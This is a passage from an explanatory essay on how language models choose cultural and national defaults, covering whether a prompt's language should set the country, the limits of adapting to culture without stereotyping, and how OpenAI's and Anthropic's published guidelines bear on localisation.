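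Some default is unavoidable, because a story about a wedding has to happen somewhere, and asking the user for the couple's region, religion and income first would make for poor storytelling. It is better for the model to choose freely and vary its choice between answers. Dhingra reports that on open-ended questions, current models tend instead to pack several perspectives into one answer and then repeat much the same answer each time.

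Because mistakes from a fixed default affect the same users every time, developers should check for harm separately in each country, particularly where users know too little about local institutions to catch a mistake.

### Should the language of the prompt decide the country?

LocQA and the audit of law and public services define a good default differently. In LocQA, the right answers to a question in Korean are those for places where people speak Korean, so an American answer counts as bias. In the audit, Wang and Suresh reject language as a guide to the country because immigrants, international students and people in diaspora communities often write in one language while living under another country's rules. A Chinese student in Boston who asks in Chinese about health insurance needs the rules in Massachusetts, but by LocQA's standard that answer would be biased.

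Language is still evidence about where someone lives. Most people who write in Korean live in Korea, though English is much weaker evidence of location. But the people who ask a particular question may not be typical of those who speak the language. People who grew up in a country rarely need to ask what its emergency number is or how its health insurance works, while newcomers do.

Suppose that 90% of a language's speakers live in its main country and 10% live abroad, and that those abroad are five times as likely to ask a chatbot about local institutions. The share of these questions that come from abroad is then

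(0.10 × 5) / (0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.36

More than a third of the questions would come from people for whom the "obvious" country is wrong. The numbers are invented, but the effect should be largest for the subjects in the audit. It should be smaller for questions anyone could ask, such as which day the working week starts.

Neither approach justifies giving the American answer to a question asked in Korean without saying so. The two approaches differ on what a model should do when it has no information beyond the language of the question. For low-stakes questions, it is sensible to guess the country from the language, provided that the model names the country. For law, tax and health care, the argument based on migrants seems stronger, because migrants are more likely to ask and less able to spot a mistake. A study of real users would help, since nobody can estimate well how likely a user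 is to mean a given country without knowing who asks what in which language.

Other cues help, but they don't always show where the user is now. In the conversations that Miao and colleagues wrote, a user might say "I am from France" or mention a French shop. That is a good reason to give temperatures in Celsius but a poor reason to explain French tax law, because people who say where they are from are often somewhere else. Models also need to use the cues they recognise, and in that study they often didn't.

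### Adapting without stereotyping

Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because adapting them is relatively safe. Each country has a standard, so a model can infer the unit from the country. They warn that adapting more broadly can reinforce stereotypes, trap users in echo chambers, override what users wanted and ignore people who belong to two cultures.

The danger grows as a custom becomes less uniform. Nearly everyone in France uses Celsius, but French people disagree about religion, marriage and how to write to a boss. Even a harmless question can have more than one right answer. Plum and colleagues mention a test question about which utensils Chinese people usually use. A model may mention only chopsticks, but the full answer also includes spoons. Naming a country in story prompts similarly narrowed the stories.

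A model that writes apologetic emails for everyone in Japan would suit the average Japanese participant but annoy one who prefers to be direct. Sakai and colleagues recommend that writing assistants adapt to each user's communication style instead. A few emails the user has already written would be better evidence of that style than their nationality, though not everyone will want to share them.

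As a rough rule, a model can adapt units, date formats and spelling as soon as it has a reasonable guess about the user's country, since mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. For laws and public services, it should rely on the country the user names. It should match the style of the user's own writing, and wait for the user to say what matters to them before assuming anything about their values.

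### What developers say their models should do

The main developers' published guidelines for model behavior support parts of this approach, but they discuss deliberate adaptation more than assumptions that nobody chose.

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company intends its models to behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version included a guideline to "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This is close to the right policy for an ambiguous date or a tax question. But the guideline does not cover how a model should recognise that it has made an assumption, which is the hard part when its developers and raters make the same one.

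OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the company's plans to adapt its models for different countries, beginning with a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Local versions can differ in wording and tone, but the company doesn't allow them to alter the facts or the balance between them. Some correct answers, such as the legal drinking age, do change with the country. The rule still makes sense if it means that the facts about each country stay the same for everyone, while the user's location determines which of them are relevant. Under that reading, it protects a student in Estonia from a slanted account of history, but it doesn't help a model work out which country is meant in a question that doesn't specify one.

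OpenAI also promises to tell users when legal requirements lead it to remove information, and to identify anything it adds. Neither promise covers an inherited default. When a chatbot answers "Wednesday", nobody has removed or added anything, but the user would benefit from knowing which date the answer refers to.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision adds guidance on context, memory and personalisation and changes some default behaviours, so wording from earlier versions may no longer apply. The announcement doesn't mention culture or location, but faithfulness to human intent still makes both relevant, because a Canadian who asks about tax doesn't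 want American rules.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and say that the document directly shapes that behaviour through training. A passage quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* expresses the hope that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". This is a demanding standard for moral advice. Developers could test whether a model meets it by asking people from those traditions, but American raters alone couldn't establish this.

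Both companies would presumably agree that some values shouldn't vary by locale. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount", and the company's red lines, which apply in every country, rule out helping with persecution or mass surveillance. If a government objects that these limits reflect one culture's priorities, treating its view as "the local culture" would leave out the people in that country who are most at risk from persecution. Similarly, if a father asks how to make his daughter accept a marriage she has refused, a model shouldn't treat his customs as the only ones that matter.

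The hard cases fall between ethical red lines and simple conventions such as units of measurement. Decent people differ, both between and within countries, on whether adult children should support their parents or how openly to disagree with a boss. A model can't avoid leaning one way on such questions, but it can state the assumptions behind its advice. For example, it can tell a user in Seoul or Chicago, "This assumes that your own career comes first," so that the user knows what to question.
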